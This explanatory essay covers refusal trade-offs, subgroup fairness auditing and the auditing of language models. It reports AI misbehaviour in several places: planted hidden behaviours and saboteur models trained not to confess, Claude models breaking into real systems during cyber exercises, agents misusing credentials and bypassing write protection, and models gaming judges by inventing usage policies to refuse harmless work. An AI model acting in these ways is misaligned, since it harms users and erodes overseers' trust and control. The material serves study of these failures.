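Individual models may still face a trade-off even though the two rates are uncorrelated across models. Differences in caution push the rates in opposite directions, as with Llama and DeepSeek, while differences in ability push them in the same direction, as with Qwen and Airavata. Across many models, these effects can cancel out. The measurements of harmful answers are also less certain than those of refusals, because the study's two judges often disagreed about harmful answers but largely agreed about refusals.

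In comparisons between newer models, one model is sometimes better at both refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones, and sometimes better at one but worse at the other. When both models used the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer chat service, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 0.47% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones, compared with 0.80% and 1.54% for Claude Sonnet 5. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 still refused fewer benign requests (none, compared with 0.59%) but gave more harmful responses (5.33%, compared with 3.33%). In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

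Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, without a system prompt, gave no harmful responses to single harmful requests about child safety and refused none of the benign ones, so both limits could be met at once on those test prompts. Longer conversations were harder, and Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout in only 88% of them.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, found no model that both scored below 15% on harmful compliance and refused less than 2% of benign requests. The Korean model Solar Open had low harmful compliance but refused about 19% of benign requests. Three other Korean models refused few benign requests but complied with harmful ones more often than the median model. These results do not rule out a future model that meets both thresholds.

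Training can also fail to find a good policy even when one exists. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on tool-use tasks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once gave a result on the same line. Yet the training data included agents that scored well on both, often by gathering information and offering the user clear options before acting. Across the data, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). The trade-off therefore came from the models or the training method, not from the tasks. Plaut used a basic form of preference training, and methods designed for several objectives might do better.

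Rewarding a wider range of responses can also help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training at OpenAI that penalises unsafe content according to its severity and rewards any help the model can safely give. If both a defender and an attacker might ask a question, the model can explain the general idea and leave out the steps an attacker would need. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer on such dual-use questions than the earlier o3 and also more helpful. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI reports similar gains from controlled experiments.

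A model's own refusal rate can be much lower than the rate users experience. Anthropic ran the tests above without the separate classifiers that guard its deployed models. For Fable 5.1, it set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some benign requests because the model is more capable of causing harm. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the earlier Fable 5, says the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Those questions are far more technical than the ones in a general refusal test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they show how a developer can remove needless refusals from a model and then reintroduce them with a classifier.

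### Equality that makes people worse off

A developer can sometimes satisfy an equality constraint by harming the group that was doing better. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses a disease in 10% of patients from a large group and 30% of patients from a small one, because it had little data on the small group. Making it miss 30% in both groups would equalize the error rates without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. Blum and Lykouris regard it as clearly inappropriate in medicine, where patients want accurate diagnoses. They accept that equality can be a useful test where people's interests conflict with the aim of accurate prediction, as in criminal justice.

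The same false solution is possible for needless refusals. On a benchmark of statements about social groups, Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latinos, compared with 8.61% overall. The related model Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who expressed pride in being Jewish. A developer could equalise the rates by refusing 16.32% of benign prompts about every group, but this would make the model less useful to most people and no better for Jewish users.

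Equalising the rate of harmful answers across groups can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Airavata, a small model developed for India, gave harmful responses to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group. Refusing every prompt that mentioned mental disability would bring that rate to zero, but people with a mental disability could no longer ask the model about it.

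Upper limits work better than equality here. If needless refusals are limited to 5% in every group, raising the rate in one group never helps another group pass. But a model can meet a limit on harmful answers by refusing everything, so each group also needs a limit on needless refusals. The rate of needless refusals should be measured only on harmless requests, and the rate of harmful answers only on harmful ones. If half of one group's requests are harmful and a fifth of another's are, a perfect model refuses 50% of the first group's requests and 20% of the second's, so requiring equal overall refusal rates would force it to make mistakes.

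### Users who want different answers

The constraints so far take for granted what counts as a good response, but people disagree about that. Suppose three equally common types of user rank responses A, B and C as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A | B | C |
| Type 2 | B | C | A |
| Type 3 | C | A | B |

In an example of Condorcet's paradox, two thirds of users prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. More data or a larger reward model wouldn't change this. Whichever of the three responses a model gives, two thirds of users would prefer a specific one of the other two.

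Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with several. Their condition, pairwise calibration, requires that for every prompt x and every pair of responses z₁ and z₂,

Σⱼ wⱼ · 1{Rⱼ(x, z₁) > Rⱼ(x, z₂)} = the share of people who prefer z₁ to z₂,

where the weights wⱼ of the reward functions Rⱼ add up to 1. In the example, three reward functions with equal weights, one for each type of user, satisfy the condition exactly. It is always feasible, because a separate reward function for every person would satisfy it. People's actual preferences therefore play the part that the true probabilities play in multicalibration.

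Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find an exact solution (assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe), even for a single prompt with all the preference shares known. But a small approximate solution always exists. One can be built by choosing k people at random and using each person's preferences as a reward function. For any pair of responses, the share of these people who prefer the first has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01. In experiments, the reward functions the team trained matched people's preferences more closely than the best possible single reward function could.

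This method represents the disagreement but doesn't determine which response a user should get. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a policy on each reward function, then either showing users several answers, choosing the policy that suits a user's stated preferences, or picking a policy at random.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that offers k responses and lets the user pick one. They measure the chance that a random user likes one of the k responses at least as much as a rival model's single response. The highest chance the model can guarantee for all possible preferences is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one response, 2/3 for two and 9/10 for nine.

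The proof that k/(k + 1) is achievable uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player offers a response, and a random user picks a favourite. In an equilibrium where all players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time by symmetry, and none can win more often by switching policies. A rival model facing k responses from the equilibrium policy is in the same position as a player who switches, so it also wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

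Standard training may lose this benefit. Suppose 51% of users prefer response A and 49% prefer B. A model trained to win two-way comparisons may learn to give A every time. Nine copies of A still satisfy only 51% of users, while offering both A and B satisfies everyone. Cai and Zheng prove that one common method of this kind can't guarantee much more than 1/2, however many responses it generates.

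Offering users more responses can resolve disagreements about tone, length or political emphasis, because each user can ignore the responses meant for others. But every response has to meet the limit on harm to third parties, because if even one of nine contains usable instructions for a weapon, an attacker will pick that one. Offering choices therefore works best for preferences that concern only the user.

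### Contradictions in written specifications

AI companies publish specifications for how their models should behave, and these documents can contradict themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate principles and sent them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The team examined such cases and found that some principles directly contradicted each other and others were too vague to settle the question.

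Disagreement between models from different companies is weak evidence of a contradiction in a specification, since each company follows its own. It is stronger evidence when the models share a specification, although differences in training could still explain it. A direct test is to check whether any response to a given request satisfies every rule. If one rule requires following a user's explicit instructions about length and another requires a full safety warning with all medical advice, no response can satisfy both when a user asks for a dose in five words. Only the company can decide which rule takes priority, though training can teach the model to break either one.

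## Can violations be found when there are too many groups and properties to list?

Developers can often find violations among more groups than anyone could list, because the search amounts to a prediction problem that ordinary learning methods handle well. But no efficient method is guaranteed to find every violation, so a search that finds none usually doesn't prove that a model meets its constraints. Automated auditors for language models have found serious failures and missed others, and their results depend heavily on how the developer sets them up.

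### Enough data, too many groups

Suppose an auditor wants to check every group that a combination of d yes-or-no attributes can describe, such as "women" or "black women under forty". Each attribute is either part of the description or not, so there are 2ᵈ groups. Kearns and colleagues point out that the data are not the obstacle, since about d/ε² examples are enough to estimate all 2ᵈ averages to within ε. With d = 18 and ε = 0.05, that means 262,144 groups and about 7,200 examples, ignoring constants. (Hoeffding's inequality gives about 3,200 for 95% confidence.)

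A computer can still check all 262,144 groups. With 100 attributes, 40,000 examples would be enough, but there are about 10³⁰ groups, and checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. Richer classes become too large to check with fewer attributes. Kearns and colleagues' experiments used linear thresholds, which take a weighted sum of a community's attributes and include the community if the sum exceeds a cut-off. With 18 attributes, these thresholds can divide the 1,994 communities in up to about 10⁴⁴ ways.

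### Auditing as prediction

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violated group is equivalent to a standard problem called weak agnostic learning. The learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and can't assume anything about where the labels came from. If some rule in a class G predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, the learner must find a rule in G that also beats chance, though perhaps by less. In an audit, the examples are people described by their protected attributes, and the labels are the classifier's decisions.

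Take a classifier that accepts half the population, and a group with share α whose acceptance rate is β above 1/2. Guess "accepted" for every member and "rejected" for everyone else. Inside the group, the guess is right for a share α(1/2 + β) of the population. Outside it, the guess is right for everyone whom the classifier rejects, which is half the population minus the rejected members, α(1/2 − β). The accuracy is therefore

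α(1/2 + β) + 1/2 − α(1/2 − β) = 1/2 + 2αβ.

If the group's acceptance rate is too low instead, swapping the two guesses gives the same result. Any group whose α · β exceeds the limit γ therefore provides a way to predict the decisions with accuracy above 1/2 + 2γ.

Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + a, the people it predicts will be accepted form a group with α · β = a/2. The most accurate rule in G therefore identifies the group with the largest violation.

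In the race-and-sex example, black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 1/2 too low. Guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, which equals 1/2 + 2 · 1/8. Guessing by race alone or by sex alone is right half the time.

For false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people whose true outcome is 0. If the acceptance rate isn't 1/2, the auditor gives accepted and rejected people different weights. The auditor needs only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for false positives, the true outcomes. An outside body could therefore audit a lender without knowing what other data the lender's model uses.

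### How hard the search can be

Computer scientists believe that weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes of rules, and auditing is hard for the same reason. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, there are populations on which every polynomial-time auditor fails when groups are defined by conjunctions or linear thresholds.

Assuming well-behaved data helps only a little. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) assumes that the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve) and that linear thresholds define the groups. If the cut-off can be anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any useful audit, provided that "learning with errors", a problem that some modern encryption relies on, is as hard as cryptographers believe. Even detecting that a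 violated group exists, without identifying it, is hard.

Hsu and colleagues do give a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed tolerance when the boundary of each group must pass through the average person, so that every group contains half the population. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that little improvement on this is possible. Under the same kind of assumption, no polynomial-time auditor for these groups can achieve a tolerance that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of attributes d grows.

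Ordinary learning methods often work anyway, because real data are rarely the worst case. The equivalence holds for each data set separately, so if boosting or logistic regression can predict a classifier's decisions on a data set, it can also audit the classifier there. Linear regression did this in Kearns and colleagues' experiments. Once regression has proposed a group, checking it to within 0.05 takes only about 740 fresh examples.

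A search that finds no violation is much harder to interpret than one that does. Hsu and colleagues note that regression offers no guarantee, even in principle, of finding the worst group. Rounding errors and shortcuts can make commercial optimisation software wrongly report that no violated group exists, even though it appears to rule out every possibility. They describe one exception, for groups that each contain half the population. An auditor can then test whether the data have the properties that the algorithm needs. If the data pass and the algorithm finds no group with a significant violation, the classifier is fair to all of those groups, up to the tolerance.

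### Groups defined in hindsight

A group can be defined after the fact, for example as everyone the classifier got wrong. Kearns and colleagues compare requiring fairness for such groups to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its training data.

Suppose a classifier accepts people by tossing a coin, so it treats every group alike. In a sample of 7,200 people, the 3,600 or so it accepts form a group with an acceptance rate of 100%. Multiplying the group's share of the sample (0.5) by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate (0.5) gives an apparent violation of 0.25, the largest possible. But this violation is due to chance, and a list of the group's members would match nobody in a new sample. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of description count as groups, and should confirm any violation on data that the search did not use.

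The same applies to prompts. The group "every prompt the model answered badly" doesn't help a developer predict the next bad answer, but "questions in Hindi about medication" might.

### Estimating multicalibration error

A regulator may want to check whether a predictor someone else trained is multicalibrated. Okoroafor's October 2026 paper bounds the number of examples this takes. Suppose the predictor has m possible values and the class of groups has VC dimension d. For small ε, estimating the multicalibration error to within ε takes at least about √d/ε² examples and at most about (d + m)/ε². With d = 100 and m = 10, that is between 10/ε² and 110/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

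Swap multicalibration is a stricter condition that allows the worst group to differ for each predicted value. Estimating its error takes between √(md)/ε² and md/ε² examples, or between about 32/ε² and 1,000/ε² in the same case.

The stricter condition needs more data but less computation. Each predicted value has its own worst group, so the auditor can run two searches per value, one for predictions that are too high and one for those that are too low. Under the ordinary condition, the auditor must find the single group with the largest total error over all values, where some predictions may be too high and others too low. Trying every combination of "too high" and "too low" for m values takes 2ᵐ searches, or 1,024 for ten values and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

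Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid this in general, even if a close approximation is enough and each single search is easy. A faster method uses fewer than 4m searches, but its answer may be off by a factor of √m. For some classes of groups, training a multicalibrated predictor is therefore easier than checking one. A learner can choose a predictor whose errors are easy to control, but a regulator has to check whatever predictor a company submits.

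### Searching for prompts instead of people

A developer can audit a language model in the same way. A judge labels the responses to a sample of real prompts as good or bad, and the developer uses a learning method to predict the bad ones from features such as topic and language. Any rule that predicts them better than chance identifies a group of prompts on which the language model does worse than usual.

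This works only for failures that already occur in the sample. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a developer needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Developers therefore also use language models to search for failures. Petri, a widely used tool from Anthropic, works as follows:

1. The developer writes seed instructions, each describing a situation or a behaviour to test.
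2. An auditor model turns a seed into a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any software tools that the target model tries to use.
3. The auditor continues the conversation, adapting to the target's replies.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour.

A fairness auditor draws people at random from a population, whereas Petri's auditor writes its own prompts. The share of bad transcripts is therefore not the rate of bad behavior users would see. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that the absolute scores mean little for this reason, although developers can use them to compare models.

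### Tests with planted failures

Researchers can measure how much an auditor misses by planting failures and counting how many it finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

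| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The investigator reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. Petri's summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them, but it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs with them, down from 60 without. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited usefulness to its default seeds, which mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

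Success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. The text-continuation tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use.

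Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, mixed them with two harmless ones, and generated about 2,100 Petri transcripts for each model from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which were which correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three models trained to sabotage.

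The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two models, and the judge usually flagged it. But the overall summaries left it out, and their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models, which also misbehaved in scattered ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As in fairness gerrymandering, the violation didn't show up in the average, although here the auditor had already found it. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide its sabotage, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the audit would catch a model that tries to avoid detection.

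### The same model under different auditors

An auditor's findings can depend heavily on its instructions. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered one target's average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. Giving it transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase came from the benchmark's abstract, which explained what to look for, and the effect disappeared when the team framed the behaviour differently. Neither resource consistently affected scores for the other two behaviours.

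The choice of auditor matters too. *ANCHOR* (2026) fine-tuned an auditor for agents that carry out real commands, and reports that this auditor drew far more harmful behaviour out of the same model than Petri did.

Capable models can also recognise an artificial scenario and behave better in it. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, addressed this with an auditor that takes over real coding sessions partway through and steers them towards a test. They asked a judge to compare transcripts with other real sessions and pick the more realistic one. The judge picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% and scenarios written from scratch 29%.

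Lim and Neo ran 900 such audits, covering three models and three kinds of overeager behaviour. Averaged over the three behaviours, the models scored almost the same, from 1.38 to 1.53 out of 10. But each model did worst on a different behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials without permission, GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around a file's write protection, and Kimi K3 most often changed code when the user had only asked a question. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing write protection completely when a rule explicitly forbade it, but Kimi K3 did not. The realistic setting didn't widen the search, because the auditor still looked only for the three behaviours that the researchers had named.

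### Scenarios missing from the list

Public test suites use fixed lists of tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks, and its score for reward hacking was the average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. A fixed list makes models easy to compare, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. But a low score covers only those scenarios, and the average can hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could mean that it cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24.

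In September 2026, Anthropic described how Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. The company's tests had left out exercises that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

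When Anthropic simulated such a setting, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. An audit that included this scenario would probably have exposed the problem within a few attempts.

Anthropic's first search for past incidents also missed one. An AI agent looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident there while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

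### What an unsuccessful search shows

When a search finds nothing, it shows that this auditor, with these instructions and this much effort, could not find a violation in the class it searched. If the auditor had enough data and checked every group on a list, the result is a guarantee for the whole list. If the auditor is a heuristic, the value of the result depends on how often the auditor finds violations that exist.

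Tests with planted failures help to estimate this. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor that would find it 58% of the time finds nothing. If the auditor never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

0.2 · 0.42 / (0.2 · 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 10%.

With an auditor that succeeds 35.5% of the time, it falls only to 14%. Both figures assume that real hidden behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are.

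Results from human searchers also show that one failed search can be weak evidence that a model has no violations. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people tried to make 26 models misbehave. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest succeeded a total of 157,308 times.

A search gives no information about a property that nobody has defined. For instance, the usual benchmarks mostly missed the loss of accuracy in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. A deliberately vague property can help because it can cover failures that nobody has thought to name. In the sabotage experiment, the researcher found many of the incriminating transcripts by sorting on a score for "bizarre" behaviour. But a model that politely agrees with a user's mistake doesn't look bizarre, so somebody has to think of that failure before an auditor can look for it.

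## What changes when the system writes text instead of predicting an outcome?

When a system writes text, a judge's opinion of the text replaces the outcome, and training can improve that opinion without improving the text. Fairness systems have no close equivalent. Their guarantees also assume that average failure rates are what matters, that future inputs resemble past ones, and that the system doesn't influence outcomes. These assumptions often fail badly for language models, but they fail for fairness systems too.

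### A judge in place of an outcome

A bank checks the payment record to see whether a borrower repaid. Rewording or rescaling the predictions doesn't change how the bank reads that record, so a predictor can score better only by predicting better. By contrast, a judge scores a language model's policy by reading the policy's own responses.

Suppose the judge catches a share t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If a share r of all responses is harmful, the judge flags

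t · r + f · (1 − r).

In this invented example, the developer requires that at most 3% of responses be harmful, and trains the model until the judge is satisfied:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are harmful | 4% | 10% |
| Harmful responses the judge catches | 50% | 5% |
| Harmless responses the judge wrongly flags | 1% | 1% |
| Responses the judge flags | 2.96% | 1.4% |

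The model breaks the limit in both columns but passes the test in both. Training appears to cut harm by more than half when the judge measures it, but actual harm rises from 4% to 10%.

### How often judges are wrong

Misses are the errors that let a harmful model pass, and some judges make many more of them than false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found this for three of the language models it used as judges. One of them, Fanar, made about fourteen misses for every false alarm with one prompt and about twenty with another. Showing Fanar a few examples reduced the ratio to about five to one.

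A judge's accuracy also depends on the topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at recognising explicit content such as violence. So the same score can mean different things in different cells of a grid of properties and groups.

Adversarial prompts make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to such prompts. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier tests on ordinary data had shown high agreement with people. The humans labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample is probably harder to judge than a random one.

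### Training against a judge's mistakes

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows what happened to a model with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, measured on new problems:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
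|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but two judges of the same size could differ a lot. Many of the accepted errors look convincing. In one, the model correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds them up and gets 31 instead of 41.

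Wang also trained models with the true answers as the reward. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then improved by 5.4 percentage points, which it didn't do under any judge. The smaller model made no detectable progress with true answers either, so the judges don't explain its failure to improve. But its accuracy did collapse under the weaker judges, and it didn't with true answers.

How far can the judge's score drift from the truth? Let a be the share of answers that are correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the gap between the share accepted and the share correct as

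(1 − a) · (share of wrong answers accepted) − a · (share of correct answers rejected).

The gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy, so a model that makes many mistakes can gain the most by exploiting the judge. To keep accuracy low, Zhou stopped a 4-billion-parameter model from reasoning step by step, then trained it on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. When the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 8.6 percentage points.

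Adding more judges only partly helped. Zhou showed the wrong answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. The share of wrong answers accepted still rose from 44% before training to 55% after, because all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and training makes answers look more plausible. Shared bias among judges can also preserve excessive caution. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when judges all rate some kind of answer as doubtful, the trained model refuses to give answers of that kind even when it could give them correctly.

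A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't predict how well it will work as a training reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of correct verdicts and trained smaller judges to imitate it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score immediately reached an agreement of 0.88 with the strong model (1 is perfect), and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 0.86. But the strong model gave poor scores to the models trained with the first judge as their reward, and excellent scores to a model trained with the second.

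That success was another exploit. The model had learned to refuse harmless requests, make up a usage policy that prohibited them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The team inspected more than 100 outputs and found this in every one. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a popular benchmark, and gave the model a win rate of about 90% in creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rewriting the strong model's instructions to include a warning about the trick didn't help.

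### Repairing the judge

One of the best repairs makes the judge solve the problem before it compares its answer with the model's. In Zhou's experiments, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%, and to zero when Zhou used a version of it as the training reward. The judge now accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The method can make results worse when the judge can't solve the problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found this in both runs on such a task. The method also needs questions with one right answer, which rules out most questions about whether advice is honest or harmful.

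A more general repair is to measure the judge's errors and adjust the limit. If b is the true limit, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, compare the share of flagged responses with

f + (t − f) · b.

For the judge in the first column of the example, the threshold is 0.01 + 0.49 · 0.03 = 2.47%, so the untrained model now correctly fails. The developer has to estimate t and f from human labels, so the method lowers the threshold further to allow for estimation error. With 2,500 human labels, 100 of them on harmful responses, and 10,000 verdicts from the judge, the threshold for 95% confidence is about 2.0%.

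The trained model, at 1.4%, would still pass. The judge rarely catches the kind of harmful responses it gives, so the old estimate of t no longer applies. Using new labels, the developer would find that t has fallen to 5% and that the threshold is at most 1.12%. Human labelling therefore has to continue throughout training, on fresh responses that are not used to compute the reward.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a reused correction can fail badly even when nobody has trained against the judge. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1, so a useless judge scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models on these questions could make the better model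 look worse, with high apparent confidence.

Fairness systems also learn from flawed labels, such as arrest records used as a proxy for crimes, and those flaws can do a lot of damage. Systems that write text therefore differ only in degree when it comes to imperfect labels. They differ in kind because their text can persuade the judge to rate it wrongly, whereas a risk score can't affect how anyone reads an arrest record.

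### Severe failures in small groups

Because rich-subgroup fairness weights each group's gap by the group's size (α · β ≤ γ), it allows severe failures in small groups. With γ = 0.005, a model that always fails on 0.5% of prompts and never on the rest still passes, because the product is just under 0.005. At a million prompts a day, that model would fail 5,000 times.

Making γ smaller requires many more examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one average to within 0.005 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 examples, and a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

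Dropping the weighting by group size can require less testing if the developer knows which group to worry about. If a model answers 300 random prompts from the group without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below 1%. Reaching the same conclusion for 1,000 such groups at once takes about 990 failure-free responses for each group. But if a group makes up 0.5% of prompts, the developer needs about 60,000 random prompts to collect 300 from that group, unless they can write realistic ones.

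Averages also don't reflect severity unless the scores do. A developer could let scores run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, so that one catastrophic response counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the range, so estimating the average to within 0.1 would take up to 1.85 million examples instead of 185. Separately limiting the share of responses above some level of severity avoids the wide range, but the limit has to be tiny, and verifying a tiny share takes many examples. Showing that fewer than one response in 100,000 is catastrophic takes about 300,000 responses without a catastrophe, and no number of such responses can show that catastrophes never happen.

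Better sampling reduces the number of examples needed to measure rare failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples risky content more often, then adjusts the weights to keep the overall estimate unbiased. Suppose a million prompts lead to 100 failures, and a classifier flags 10,000 prompts that include 90 of the failures. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would include about one failure. If the developer samples 5,000 of the flagged prompts and 5,000 of the rest, the sample will include about 45.

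Each sampled failure among the risky prompts stands for two, and each one among the rest stands for 198. The estimate is right on average, but sampling a single failure that the classifier didn't flag as risky would roughly triple it. Risk-based sampling therefore measures known dangers very well but is much weaker for unknown ones.

Predicting outcomes and writing text differ only in degree in how well they tolerate rare failures. A lender can't reliably measure its model's errors on tiny groups either, but one wrongly refused loan does limited harm, whereas one written response could contribute to a disaster.

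### When the mix of prompts changes

The basic guarantees assume that people in the training sample and people who encounter the system later come from the same fixed distribution. Some users of a language model deliberately break this assumption by reusing and sharing prompts that get around its safeguards. Developers also test models in settings that differ from real use. Anthropic's audits, for example, left out the kind of exercise in which its models later broke into real systems.

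Multigroup guarantees do survive one kind of change. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the outcomes for any given input do not. Let w(x) be how many times more common an input is in use than it was in testing. A predictor's average error in use then equals

E[w(x) · (y − f(x))],

where the average is over the test distribution. If w is a weighted sum of group functions, the limits on those groups also limit this error.

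Suppose 80% of test prompts are in English and 20% in Hindi, but real use is split equally. Then w is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for English and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for Hindi. If the size-weighted error for each language was at most 0.01 in testing, the average error in use is at most 0.625 · 0.01 + 2.5 · 0.01, or about 0.031. The developer doesn't need to know the new mix in advance, a property called universal adaptability. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a general version that also holds approximately when the class of functions can only approximate w. The same calculation works for limits on a policy's harm scores if the policy and the judge stay the same.

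*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) uses multicalibration to estimate how common something is, such as harmful content. The standard method, which corrects for a judge's average error rates, fails under covariate shift (when the mix of inputs changes), but multicalibration is enough to make the estimate unbiased.

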